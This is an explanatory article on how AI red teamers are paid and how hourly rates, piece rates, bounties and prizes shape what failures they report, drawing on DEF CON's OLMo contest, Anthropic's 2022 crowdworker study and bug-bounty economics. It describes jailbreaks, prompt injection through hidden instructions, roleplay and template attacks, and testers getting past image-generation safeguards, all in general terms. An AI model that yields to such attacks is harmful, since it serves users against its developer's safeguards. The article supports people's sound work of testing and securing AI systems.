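# How AI red teamers are paid and how pay shapes what they find

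## What do AI red teamers do, and how are they paid?

Red teamers, also called testers, deliberately try to make an AI system fail or misbehave so that its developer can find and fix the faults. Some are employees of the company that built the system. Others are contractors, academics, security specialists, hobbyists or members of the public who have signed up for an afternoon. Software can do part of the job, since one AI model can generate attacks on another, but companies still recruit people for it. Some testers earn an hourly wage, some are paid only if they report a failure that the company accepts, and some are unpaid. Testers who know which faults will earn them money have a reason to look for those first, so the form of pay may affect which faults a company learns about.

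### From an attempt to a report

In August 2024 the AI Village, a volunteer group that runs events at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, invited attendees to find faults in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. One winner described the contest in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Participants received OLMo's model card, the document in which a developer states what a model is for and how well it performs. To win money they had to show that the card was wrong or left out something important.

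The tester noticed that the card didn't mention legal advice. Posing as a lawyer with a case about food trucks, the tester asked OLMo to summarise Nevada's "AI Sanitation Bill", which does not exist. OLMo produced a summary anyway, with a bill number and the standards the bill would set.

One invented bill proves little, because language models vary in their answers and all of them get some facts wrong. So the tester wrote eight prompts that drew out false statements about the law, measured how often each one worked, and submitted a report with the statistics. The judges said the report was promising but needed 20 different prompts, so the tester wrote 12 more and resubmitted it. The organisers then added a warning to OLMo's model card that the model might give professional advice by accident and was no substitute for a qualified person. The tester won the grand prize for the best single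 submission.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the judges' side. Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports, and the panel had to triage them, which means checking them for validity, severity and duplication. The panel asked whether each failure was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. Reports first went through quick checks, and only those that passed got a full review. Most went back to their writers at the first stage. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 pool.

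### The vocabulary

A *finding* is a documented failure that a tester reports. The failure is usually a flaw, which *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a stated or implied policy about an AI system's safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw need not have hurt anyone yet. When one causes harm in the real world, the event is an incident. The invented Nevada bill was a flaw. The judges at DEF CON also knew of two incidents in which lawyers had filed court briefs citing cases that a chatbot had made up.

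*Severity* is how much harm a failure could do if someone exploited it. Developers often ask testers to rate it low, medium or high. Security researchers tend to use steeper scales. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave a critical vulnerability 8 points and an informational one 1 point. They were copying industry reward schemes, which pay far more for the worst faults. With language models, the rating can be a matter of opinion. McGregor and colleagues' panel found that the harm in an answer sometimes depended on what the user wanted it for, or on which country's laws and taboos applied.

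*Novelty* is how much a finding differs from failures the developer already knows about. Testers can only guess at this, because developers often keep their lists of known failures internal. At DEF CON, the most common reason for rejecting a report was that it gave another example of a familiar weakness.

Many of those reports were *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. A *universal jailbreak* works across a whole set of forbidden requests. During the first day, the organisers introduced two rewards, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for proof of a systematic failure. By that evening they had stopped paying the $50 for jailbreaks, because participants could mass-produce them. According to McGregor and colleagues, the smaller reward also helped by keeping one security engineer in the competition long enough to learn how to demonstrate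 systematic failures and earn $2,350 in total.

A programme's *scope* is the range of systems and kinds of failure it pays for. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March covers, among other things, *prompt injection*, in which someone hijacks an AI agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, including those that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. However, OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risk. Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme.

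A tester may therefore do good work and learn later that nobody will pay for it. When Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI failures, they found that the scope was often unclear even after a careful reading of the rules. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told them that they need to know the model, its version, and how and from where the tester accessed it to fix a fault, but most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

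### Why developers use outsiders

OpenAI has brought in external red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for doing so.

Outside testers discover new risks. When they tested GPT-4o's speech feature, they found that the model sometimes imitated the voice of the person talking to it, unprompted. They also stress-test the safeguards a company has already built. Testers of DALL-E found a class of requests that got past its defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Outsiders bring expertise that a software company lacks, in areas such as law, medicine or regional politics. Scientists, for example, helped judge how well OpenAI's o1 models could plan biological experiments. Finally, outsiders'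 assessments are independent, which reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest and gives other people more reason to trust the results.

These purposes require different things from a tester. Someone hunting for a hole in a safeguard either finds one or doesn't. An independent biologist who spends a week with a model and sees no cause for alarm has also given the company useful information, but would earn nothing under a scheme that pays only for finding failures.

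Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testing also has drawbacks. It takes a lot of time and money, spreads knowledge of how to misuse a model, and exposes people to disturbing material. For those exposed, they recommend mental health support, informed consent and fair compensation. Company staff encounter disturbing material too. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming inside organisations, testers consistently reported that their employers did not acknowledge the psychological toll. One described a team where managers had gradually handed all the testing for pornographic content to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

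### The forms of pay

| Form of pay | What triggers payment | Who bears the risk of finding nothing | Who typically receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rate | Time spent testing | The developer | Contractors, often through a staffing or data-labelling firm |
| Piece rate | Each completed unit of work, such as one conversation with the model, whatever it turns up | The developer | Crowdworkers on online task platforms |
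| Fixed fee (or stipend) | Taking part in an exercise, or being available for a period | The developer | Subject experts, security professionals, participants in academic studies |
| Bounty | A finding that meets published rules | The tester | Independent security and safety researchers |
| Contest prize | A high rank, or reaching a set goal before the deadline | The tester | Professionals, students and hobbyists who enter a public competition |
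| Unpaid early access | No payment; the tester gets to use a model before its public release | The tester, who has given the time for free | Safety researchers, academics, and artists in the case of image and video tools |

The third column covers only one kind of risk. A crowdworker on a piece rate gets paid for a fruitless conversation, but one who works slowly and carefully earns less per hour than one who rushes. Someone on a fixed fee also earns less per hour if the job takes longer than expected. A bounty hunter can find a real failure and still earn nothing, because another tester reported it first or the rules exclude it. In a contest, a good finding may lose to a better one.

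Real programmes also mix these forms of pay. The DEF CON event, for example, paid bounties for acceptable reports and added prizes for the best ones. Salaried employees, who have no separate row in the table, are much like hourly workers because a week without findings does not reduce that week's pay, though it may affect their prospects.

Early access is harder to value. In *Early access for safety testing*, a call for applications that closed in January 2025, OpenAI invited safety and security researchers to try its next models, build new evaluations and demonstrate dangerous capabilities under controlled conditions. The call mentioned no fee, and OpenAI presented the programme as an addition to its formal red teaming. Researchers may want such access badly because it lets them publish or build on a model before their rivals can. Ahmad and colleagues list this head start among the drawbacks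 of external red teaming and call it "picking early winners".

### How much the pay varies, and how little of it is public

The best overview of actual practice is *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 228 exercises and methods. Of these, 38 used human testers and 190 were automated. The human exercises lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Pay ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for experts, and some organisers offered rewards for performance. Others appealed to conscience. One wrote in its instructions that participants' contributions could help safety measures keep up with AI's growing abilities.

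The $38 went to each of 20 people in South Korea who had attended universities outside Seoul and had experienced the common prejudice that such graduates are inferior. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked them to get chatbots to express that prejudice in a single session of 120 to 150 minutes, so the pay was roughly $15 to $19 an hour. Money was probably not the main attraction. 117 people had volunteered, and the participants reported a sense of protecting others from harm as well as stress.

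Lin and colleagues paid the $2,000 as a flat fee to each of ten cybersecurity professionals and asked them for at least ten hours of work. That comes to at most $200 an hour, well above the $60 an hour the paper gives for a professional penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission). But these professionals were attacking a university's computer network, not testing an AI model, so that the researchers could compare them with AI agents doing the same job. The $2,000 is therefore better evidence of what security expertise costs than of what AI red teamers earn. It is also more than fifty times the lower payment, but the hourly rate is closer to ten times as high.

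It would be unwise to conclude much more from the range, because so few organisers disclose their terms. In an appendix that sorts the human exercises by incentive, Feffer and colleagues list 12 of the 38 works as offering money and 2 as offering something else. The other 24 appear under neither heading. Some of their testers may have been salaried staff or volunteers, and some may have received unreported fees. Even where the kind of pay is known, the amount often isn't. Feffer and colleagues compare five well-known exercises in detail but give a dollar figure for only two, the Korean study and the university network. For the other three, they list only crowdworker payment or prize money.

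Feffer and colleagues also did not test whether pay changes results. The attackers in their experiment were AI models, which don't need money, and the researchers marked incentives as "not applicable" to their simulations. They instead varied the written instructions across 22,500 attacks. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as switching to a different target model (about 1.31). Testers also learn what to look for from pay rules, so those rules might affect results in a similar way.

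Contracts are one likely reason for the silence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside organisations that assess its models before release. One clause makes the agreement's terms and conditions confidential, so an assessor who revealed the fee would presumably be in breach. OpenAI treats these assessments as separate from red teaming, and its contracts with red teamers may differ. Much less is public about pay under private contracts between developers and testers than about pay in bounties, contests and academic studies, because organisers of bounties and contests have to advertise their rewards to attract entrants, and academics usually report what they paid participants.

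## Why would the form of pay change what testers look for?

Few developers disclose what they pay their testers, so this section starts with economic theory. Economists would call this a principal–agent problem, in which a principal (the developer) hires an agent (the tester) whose work the principal can't fully observe. The developer sees the tester's reports but not how many hours the tester worked or how they were spent, and a good tester can work hard and still find little. A fixed sum gives the tester no financial reason to try harder. If the developer pays only for results, the tester bears the risk of bad luck and will want extra money for that.

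In the standard models the agent had a single task, so pay could affect only how hard the agent worked. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, some of them hard to measure. One example was the debate over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Similarly, a factory worker paid per item may make more goods of lower quality, or mistreat shared machines. Incentive pay therefore also affects where workers put their effort, and a strong reward for the parts of a job that the principal can measure draws effort away from the rest.

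### Measured and unmeasured work

Suppose a tester has two duties. One is to report failures, which the developer can count. The other is to search thoroughly, including in places where nothing turns up, which the developer has no good way to measure. Thorough searching therefore earns nothing extra, so even a small bonus for reports gives the tester a reason to spend every hour on reporting. If the developer needs both duties done, it does best to drop the bonus and pay a fixed wage, because the tester then has no reason to favour either duty and may as well follow instructions.

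In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a home renovation, the client can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. They prove that if the job is worthless without those qualities, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

The model behind the proof makes several assumptions:

- Pay is a fixed sum plus a constant rate for measured performance.
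- The agent decides once, at the start, how to divide the effort.
- Errors in measuring performance follow a bell curve.
- The agent's dislike of risk does not change with wealth.
- The agent's personal cost depends only on the total effort, so an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on another.
- Agents will do a certain amount of work without any incentive, because they don't find all work unpleasant.

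The most important assumption here is that effort on one task substitutes for effort on the other. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach students to think, a bonus for basic skills would help with both. Some red teaming work is complementary in this way. The DEF CON engineer, for example, progressed from earning $50 rewards to finding systematic failures.

A field experiment in five Chinese factories gives the theory some support. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*) offered 126 workers a bonus for making more clocks, alarms and GPS devices, and secretly hired inspectors to check the quality of each worker's output. Hourly output rose by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. Nearly all of the change came from workers whose normal pay was a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29% and their defect rate by 97%, whereas workers already on piece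 rates produced only 3.7% more, with no statistically significant change in defects. The 2018 journal version draws the same distinction. A developer should therefore expect a larger shift in behaviour from adding a payment per finding to an hourly wage than from adjusting an existing bounty.

Earlier tests of the theory had mixed results, though most found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues think this is because the employers in those studies could usually see the quality of the work. One car-glass company that paid by the windscreen, for instance, made fitters replace any faulty ones at their own cost. Triage plays a similar role in a bounty programme, since developers check quality when they reject weak reports, but it gives testers no credit for a thorough search that ends without a report.

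### An invented example: 40 hours of testing

The same reasoning applies to the choice between kinds of finding. Suppose a tester has *T* hours to divide among them and turns up findings of kind *i* at a rate of *r<sub>i</sub>* per hour. Each one is worth *v<sub>i</sub>* to the developer, who pays *b<sub>i</sub>* for it. If the tester spends *t<sub>i</sub>* hours on each kind, then:

- the tester's expected pay is the sum of *t<sub>i</sub>* × *r<sub>i</sub>* × *b<sub>i</sub>*
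- the expected value to the developer is the sum of *t<sub>i</sub>* × *r<sub>i</sub>* × *v<sub>i</sub>*

A tester who cares only about expected pay will spend all *T* hours on the kind with the highest *r<sub>i</sub>* × *b<sub>i</sub>*, while the developer would prefer the kind with the highest *r<sub>i</sub>* × *v<sub>i</sub>*.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester has 40 hours. An easy finding takes half an hour on average and is worth $20 to the developer, a novel one takes 20 hours and is worth $2,000, and a severe one takes 200 hours and is worth $50,000. An hour of searching is therefore worth $40 to the developer if spent on easy findings, $100 if spent on novel ones and $250 if spent on severe ones. The developer could pay $80 an hour, a flat $100 per finding, or a tiered bounty of $10 for an easy finding, $1,500 for a novel one and $25,000 for a severe one.

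| If all 40 hours go into one kind of finding | Easy | Novel | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of findings | 80 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Expected value to the developer | $1,600 | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| Chance of finding nothing | Almost none | 14% | 82% |
| Pay at $80 an hour | $3,200 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Expected pay at $100 per finding | $8,000 | $200 | $20 |
| Expected pay under the tiers | $800 | $3,000 | $5,000 |

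The flat bounty produces the worst outcome because paying the same for every finding rewards whatever is quickest to find. The tester collects $8,000 for 80 easy findings worth $1,600 and has no reason to look for anything else.

The tiers make severe findings the most profitable, and the developer expects to pay $5,000 for $10,000 of value. But a severe finding takes ten times as long as a novel one, so the tester will prefer novel findings unless the severe bounty is more than ten times as high, or over $15,000 here.

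With hourly pay, the tester earns the same whatever they look for. If the tester follows an instruction to hunt for severe failures, the developer expects to gain $6,800 after wages, which is $1,800 more than under the tiers. If the tester spends the week on easy findings instead, the developer loses $1,600. Hourly pay is therefore better for the developer than the tiers only if testers spend at least 79% of their hours looking for severe failures, assuming the rest go into easy findings. A developer who can supervise testers closely might expect to reach that share, but supervision is hard because a week of honest searching for severe failures usually finds nothing.

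### Risk

If severe findings turn up at random, at an average of one per 200 hours, a tester has a chance of *e*<sup>−0.2</sup>, or about 82%, of finding none in 40 hours. A tester needs about 139 hours for an even chance of finding one. After 600 hours, or 15 full-time weeks, about 5% of testers would still have earned nothing. Only the developer can spread this risk. If 100 testers each work 40 hours, the developer can expect around 20 severe findings, while about 82 of the testers go unpaid.

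People who dislike risk will accept a lower expected income to avoid it. Holmstrom and Milgrom value the agent's position as expected pay, minus the personal cost of the effort, minus a risk premium of ½ × ρ × the variance of pay, where ρ measures how much the agent dislikes risk. For tasks that don't affect each other, the best rate of reward is *B*′ / (1 + ρ*C*″σ²). *B*′ is the value of a little more effort to the principal, *C*″ is how steeply the agent's marginal cost of effort rises with effort, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. The principal should therefore weaken the incentive when the agent dislikes risk more or when luck affects measured results more.

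In the invented example, pay depends heavily on luck. Its standard deviation is about $11,200 for a tester who hunts severe findings under the tiers and about $2,100 for one who hunts novel findings. The formula for the premium assumes a bell curve, which poorly describes pay that is usually zero and occasionally $25,000. But we can work out the effect of risk directly while keeping Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption about the agent's attitude to it. Suppose testers were offered a coin toss for $25,000 or nothing, and could take a fixed amount of cash instead. Those who would accept less than about $9,600 should prefer hourly work at $80 an hour to hunting severe findings under the tiers. If no hourly work is available, those who would accept less than about $8,900 should switch to novel findings.

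The coin toss is worth $12,500 on average, so a person could give either answer without being extremely cautious. Many people who need to pay rent would probably accept less. The tiers may therefore fail to direct some testers toward severe failures even though the expected pay is right. They may also select for testers with savings or a salary from another job.

### Other work and the shrinking supply of easy findings

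Testers can also leave. Suppose the tester in the example can earn $80 an hour elsewhere. As testers use up the easy findings, the tester makes fewer of them per hour, and at 0.8 an hour the flat bounty pays no more than the other job. The tester then quits without ever turning to novel findings, which earn $5 an hour under the flat bounty, or to severe ones, which earn 50 cents an hour.

Security researchers do seem to behave like this. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for companies. Discoveries peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then fell roughly as time to the power of −0.4. At that rate, the tenth week would yield about 40% as many findings as the first.

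Within a single programme, later bugs paid more, but not enough to offset the falling chance of finding them. A researcher's cumulative reward rose with the number of bugs *k* as *k*<sup>1.40</sup>, while the chance of finding that many fell as *k*<sup>−1.85</sup>, so the expected payoff, the product of the two, shrank as *k*<sup>−0.45</sup>. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff grew slightly, as *k*<sup>0.19</sup>, so it made sense for researchers to move on to other programmes. In Maillart and colleagues' simplest regression, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to each existing one. They lacked data on researchers' hours, so they could not calculate earnings per hour.

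Competition adds to the problem because bounty programmes usually pay only for the first valid report of a fault. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) extends a model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang in which expert researchers race attackers to find severe bugs, while less expert researchers look only for minor ones. Experts join only if their expected reward outweighs the burden of searching and of taking part, such as the time it takes to prove that a bug is real. Each expert who joins reduces the others' chances of being first. In the paper's simulation, increasing the burden of taking part cut the number of experts from about 26 to 9. Those who stayed each searched harder, but total searching still fell, and attackers found more of the severe bugs first.

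People who find some kinds of software flaws can sell them to another buyer instead of claiming a bounty. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), the exploit broker Crowdfense was reportedly offering $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for previously unknown ways to break into an iPhone. Those prices are for exclusive, working attacks, though, while a bounty programme requires only enough evidence to fix the flaw.

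### When bonuses improve the work

All of this assumes that people do better work when good work pays more. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) tested that on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small sums. Workers earned 50 cents for proofreading an article with 20 planted typos. Some could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found, and they found 1.3 more on average than workers with no bonus. Workers who got the extra dollar regardless of performance also found 1.3 more, but cost $1.50 each instead of an average of $0.97.

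A five-cent bonus made little difference, but across the range that Ho and colleagues tried, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found. The target for earning the bonus mattered less than its size, unless the target was extreme. When workers had to find every typo that others had found, the bonus produced no significant improvement, perhaps because some gave up. A large bounty for a severe failure could have the same problem if testers believe they can't earn it.

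Bonuses also worked when people had to spot differences between pictures, but had little or no effect on two other tasks. One was copying handwriting, where workers were already 95% accurate without a bonus. The other was transcribing recordings of heavily accented speech. Accuracy there was only about 75%, which left plenty of room to improve, but workers who spent longer did no better. Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if more effort leads to better work, and they suspect that bonuses help only with such tasks. Their evidence is a correlation across four tasks, with time spent as a proxy for effort. They suggest that anyone considering a bonus first run a small trial on fixed pay and check whether people who take longer do better work.

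Red teaming probably includes both kinds of task. Two hours of searching for easy failures will usually turn up more of them than one hour will. In the invented example, an extra hour of searching for severe failures adds only half a percentage point to the chance of success, and someone without the right skills might search for months and find nothing. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between effort and pay in bug hunting as partly a matter of luck and very different from one researcher to the next. A higher bounty can't give testers a skill they lack, though it may attract someone who has it.

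Ho and colleagues also found that workers' beliefs about whether they will be paid affect their work. Among workers without a bonus, those guaranteed their pay if they found at least one typo found 1.5 fewer typos than those given no such promise. Although their pay was nominally fixed, workers without the guarantee were apparently working harder for fear that their work would be rejected. The researchers therefore model a worker as choosing a quality of work, *q*, to maximise *p* × Pr(base | *q*) + *b* × Pr(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*). Here *p* is the base pay, *b* is the bonus, *c*(*q*) is the cost of the effort, and the probabilities are the worker's own estimates of the chance of receiving each payment.

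Such guesses could change a bounty hunter's plans, because unclear rules can have the same effect as a smaller reward. Suppose the tester in the invented example thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer will reject a severe finding as out of scope or as a duplicate. The $25,000 bounty is then worth $12,500, or $62.50 per hour of searching, which is less than the $75 an hour from novel findings.

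The experiments are limited evidence about red teaming. The picture task took under nine minutes on average, and workers could improve on only one thing in each task. The experiments show that a bonus can raise effort, but not whether it would also shift testers from looking for one kind of failure to another. The factory experiment is more informative about that.

### What the model leaves out

Testers respond to pay in different ways, which the 40-hour example leaves out. Wang and colleagues distinguish professional researchers, for whom bounties are a major source of income, from incidental ones, who come across a bug while using a product for something else. Incidental researchers need to be paid enough to make writing a report worthwhile, but a higher reward is unlikely to make them look for bugs. Some testers are motivated by reputation, curiosity or a sense of duty, and payment can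 weaken these motives.

The example also assumes that everyone knows how long each kind of finding takes and that the developer can tell the kinds apart. In practice, no one knows in advance how many severe failures a new model has. When one label pays $10 and another $25,000, testers have good reason to argue for the higher one. Severity can be a matter of opinion, so some of these disputes would have no clear answer.

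The example also leaves out the cost of triage. In a rough calculation for software flaws, Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert needs half an hour to two hours to validate a report, at $100 to $250 an hour. At those rates, checking the tester's 80 easy findings would take 40 to 160 hours and cost $4,000 to $40,000, for findings worth $1,600 in total. A simple jailbreak may be quicker to check than a software flaw, but even at $20 a report, checking would cost as much as the findings are worth.

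Finally, the example assumes that the speed of each search stays constant, but AI tools are changing it. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Computer Weekly that bounties in effect paid hunters for their effort and skill, and that AI tools undermine this arrangement. Pesoli and colleagues expect the tools to make unverified reports easy to produce and careful validation more valuable. If software let the tester produce 20 easy findings an hour instead of 2, the $10 tier would pay $200 an hour, well above the $125 from severe findings. The tester would go back to easy findings and send the developer 800 reports a week. To prevent that, the developer would have to cut the lowest bounty to about $6 or stop paying it, much as the organisers at DEF CON did with their $50 reward for jailbreaks.

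## What does pay by the hour or by the task buy?

Testers paid by the hour or by the task earn money even if they find nothing. Paying by the task also rewards speed, and the quickest way to produce another conversation is often to copy the last one. Paying by the hour removes that incentive but doesn't direct the tester's effort, so the developer has to rely on instructions, supervision and the tester's hope of more work.

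### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paid mostly by the task in its early red teaming. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on the company's models between November 2021 and June 2022. Those models were far weaker than today's, but few developers have published as much about what they paid testers and what they got in return.

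Each worker held a conversation with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At every turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, usually after one to four turns, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). A set was five conversations, usually on five different topics. The researchers suggested some topics but let workers choose, partly to encourage creativity and partly so that workers could avoid subjects they found upsetting.

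Of the 324 workers, 307 came from Mechanical Turk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 a set. The other 17 came from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and earned $20 an hour. The Mechanical Turk workers could finish at least two sets an hour, which paid at least $15 to $19, when California's minimum wage was $15. A worker who finished four sets in an hour would have made $30 to $38. Pay did not depend on success. At the piece rate, workers earned $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation. Workers on average rated about 35% of their attacks successful, so Anthropic paid piece-rate workers roughly $4.30 to $5.40 for each success they claimed.

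Some workers filled a set quickly by writing a request for an insulting word with two blanks in it, then sending it repeatedly with different words in the blanks. Ganguli and colleagues call this low-quality data and attribute it to the pay. In their account, people on Mechanical Turk have a reason to develop such shortcuts because they earn more by completing more tasks in the same time. The instructions asked workers to be creative, but those who weren't still got paid. The researchers note that many of the template attacks duplicate one another but don't give a count, so it is hard to tell how much of the budget was wasted.

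About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. They averaged around 620 conversations each, while the other workers averaged fewer than 30. The dataset therefore mostly reflects the habits and imagination of 50 people, though prolific workers aren't necessarily careless. An open-ended piece rate makes this concentration likely, since anyone who finds the work worthwhile can keep going.

When reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic, the most common topics included discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence and bullying. Attempts to elicit non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating, were also common and succeeded relatively often. Workers on a piece rate had no financial reason to notice this and shift their effort. Their attacks still varied somewhat, and included a small group of subtle attempts to elicit misinformation and 916 attempts to extract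 personal details.

If Anthropic had paid workers for successful attacks, their pay would have depended heavily on who reviewed each attack, because people disagreed about what counted as success. Three reviewers rated each attack in a sample of 1,000, using the same scale as the worker who had made it. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. Agreement among the worker and the three reviewers was 0.32. Reducing the scale to a yes or no raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the worker raised it to 0.55.

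Anthropic's own staff also tested the models informally and found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data, including a class they called roleplay attacks. The models had also learned some Python, but the researchers saw no attempt to misuse this ability. The staff had built the models and knew much more about them, so the piece rate may not explain what the crowdworkers missed, although someone who earns $1.50 a conversation has little reason to spend an hour learning what else a model can do. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that domain experts might have tried code, and that the instructions could have mentioned it.

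The study can't separate the effect of pay from these other causes. The researchers randomly assigned workers to models, but not to forms of pay. There were only 17 hourly testers, and they came from a different website and had a closer relationship with Anthropic. The analysis controls for the website, but only to check that the conclusions about the models still held. Since the public dataset marks which attacks came from Upwork, anyone could compare how often the two groups used templates. Even a large difference would be hard to interpret, though, because the hourly group was so small and the groups differed in so much besides pay.

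The researchers' explanation for the templates is still plausible. In *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) compared unpaid and paid crowdworkers and found that an organiser can use financial incentives to trade quality for speed. They found that Mechanical Turk's payment system also gives workers indirect incentives, which is another reason to be careful when comparing Mechanical Turk with Upwork.

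### Hourly rates in 2025 and 2026

Several companies now recruit red teamers as hourly contractors and place them on AI developers' projects. Mercor's July 2026 notice, *AI Safety Red Teamer*, requires a degree and at least five years' experience in a field such as cybersecurity, investigative journalism or the life sciences. OpenTrain AI's *AI Safety Red Teamer* (2026) lists the same rate and minimum experience and nearly the same duties, so the two notices may be for the same project and should probably count as one piece of evidence.

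Claru, another recruiter, has advertised a part-time job testing models against a list of failure types (*AI Safety Red Teamer*, 2026) and a better-paid job focused on jailbreaks (*LLM Jailbreak Red Teamer*, 2026). Trajectory Labs wanted someone to work full-time for two months on a leading laboratory's unreleased products. In late July, OpenTrain AI (2026) was looking for people to test chatbots in particular languages.

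| Job | Advertiser | Date | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester in English and Bengali, or English and Odia | OpenTrain AI | July 2026 | $20–$22 |
| Tester in English and Portuguese | OpenTrain AI | July 2026 | $29–$45 |
| Part-time tester working from a list of failure types | Claru | January 2026 | $35–$45 |
| Tester in English and Danish, or English and Dutch | OpenTrain AI | July 2026 | $48–$62 |
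| Tester of unreleased products | Trajectory Labs | Late 2025 | $50–$80 |
| Jailbreak specialist | Claru | July 2026 | $55–$100 |
| Tester with a degree and five years' experience | Mercor | July 2026 | $70–$84 |
| Quality lead for red teaming projects | OpenTrain AI | July 2026 | Up to $100 |

Skill explains only part of the spread. OpenTrain AI classes both the Bengali and the Danish job as expert level, yet the Danish one pays two to three times as much. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, AlgorithmWatch's investigation of the AI training business, found that companies such as Outlier hire globally and pay whatever is customary in each country, which is a likely reason for the gap. The investigation also found a black market in European workers' accounts, so a company that pays European rates can't always be sure that a European is doing the work.

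AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* covers more of the market, using the platforms' public job boards. On 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate for red teaming and AI safety jobs open to US residents was $90 an hour, the same as for mathematics and science jobs. Platform medians ranged from $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery, with Alignerr at $63 and Handshake AI at $95. Mercor's median is well below the $70 to $84 in its July notice, so a platform's median may depend heavily on which jobs are open that day.

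These are advertised rates, and testers may receive different amounts. Companies' own averages need at least as much caution. Business Insider reported in November 2025 that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had put its average pay at $95 an hour and that of rivals such as Scale and Surge at about $30, but those figures cover all kinds of AI training work and come from a competitor of Scale and Surge.

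One hour's pay at the $90 median would have bought 47 to 60 conversations at Anthropic's 2022 piece rate. The better purchase depends on whether the developer needs many examples, perhaps to train a filter, or a few failures that take expertise to find.

### From an hourly rate to an income

How much a red teamer earns at an hourly rate depends on how many hours they get. One job board's copy of Alignerr's *AI Red Team Tester* listing shows a salary of $166,400, which is the midpoint of the advertised range, $80 an hour, multiplied by 40 hours and 52 weeks. But Alignerr was offering an hourly contract of 10 to 40 hours a week. At 10 hours a week, the same rate comes to $41,600 a year if the work lasts all year.

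The work may not last. Mercor's terms allow projects to end early "depending on needs and performance". Its *AI Red-Teamer* job is closed, and the page now directs applicants to a standing pool of data analysts, who may wait from a week to several months for a match. One Mercor contractor told Business Insider that a project had closed and a similar one had replaced it at $10 an hour less. In a separate report on people training AI for Uber and Google, Business Insider found that some contractors got nearly full-time hours while others got none and had to check again the following week. Neither report is specifically about red teaming, though Mercor also recruits red teamers.

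The screenwriter Ruth Fowler has been paid both by the hour and by the task. In *I Work in Hollywood* (2026), she reports working 20 contracts on five platforms in eight months, or one every 12 days on average. A tester who changes projects that often has little time to learn how any one model fails, and testers probably need that knowledge to find the less obvious failures.

Some of the work is also unpaid. OpenTrain AI asks candidates for a sample report and a skills check that may be "paid or unpaid". Five unpaid hours before a 20-hour project would reduce a $70 hourly rate to $56. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unpaid training and waiting for work among the problems, along with time pressure and unclear standards for judging work.

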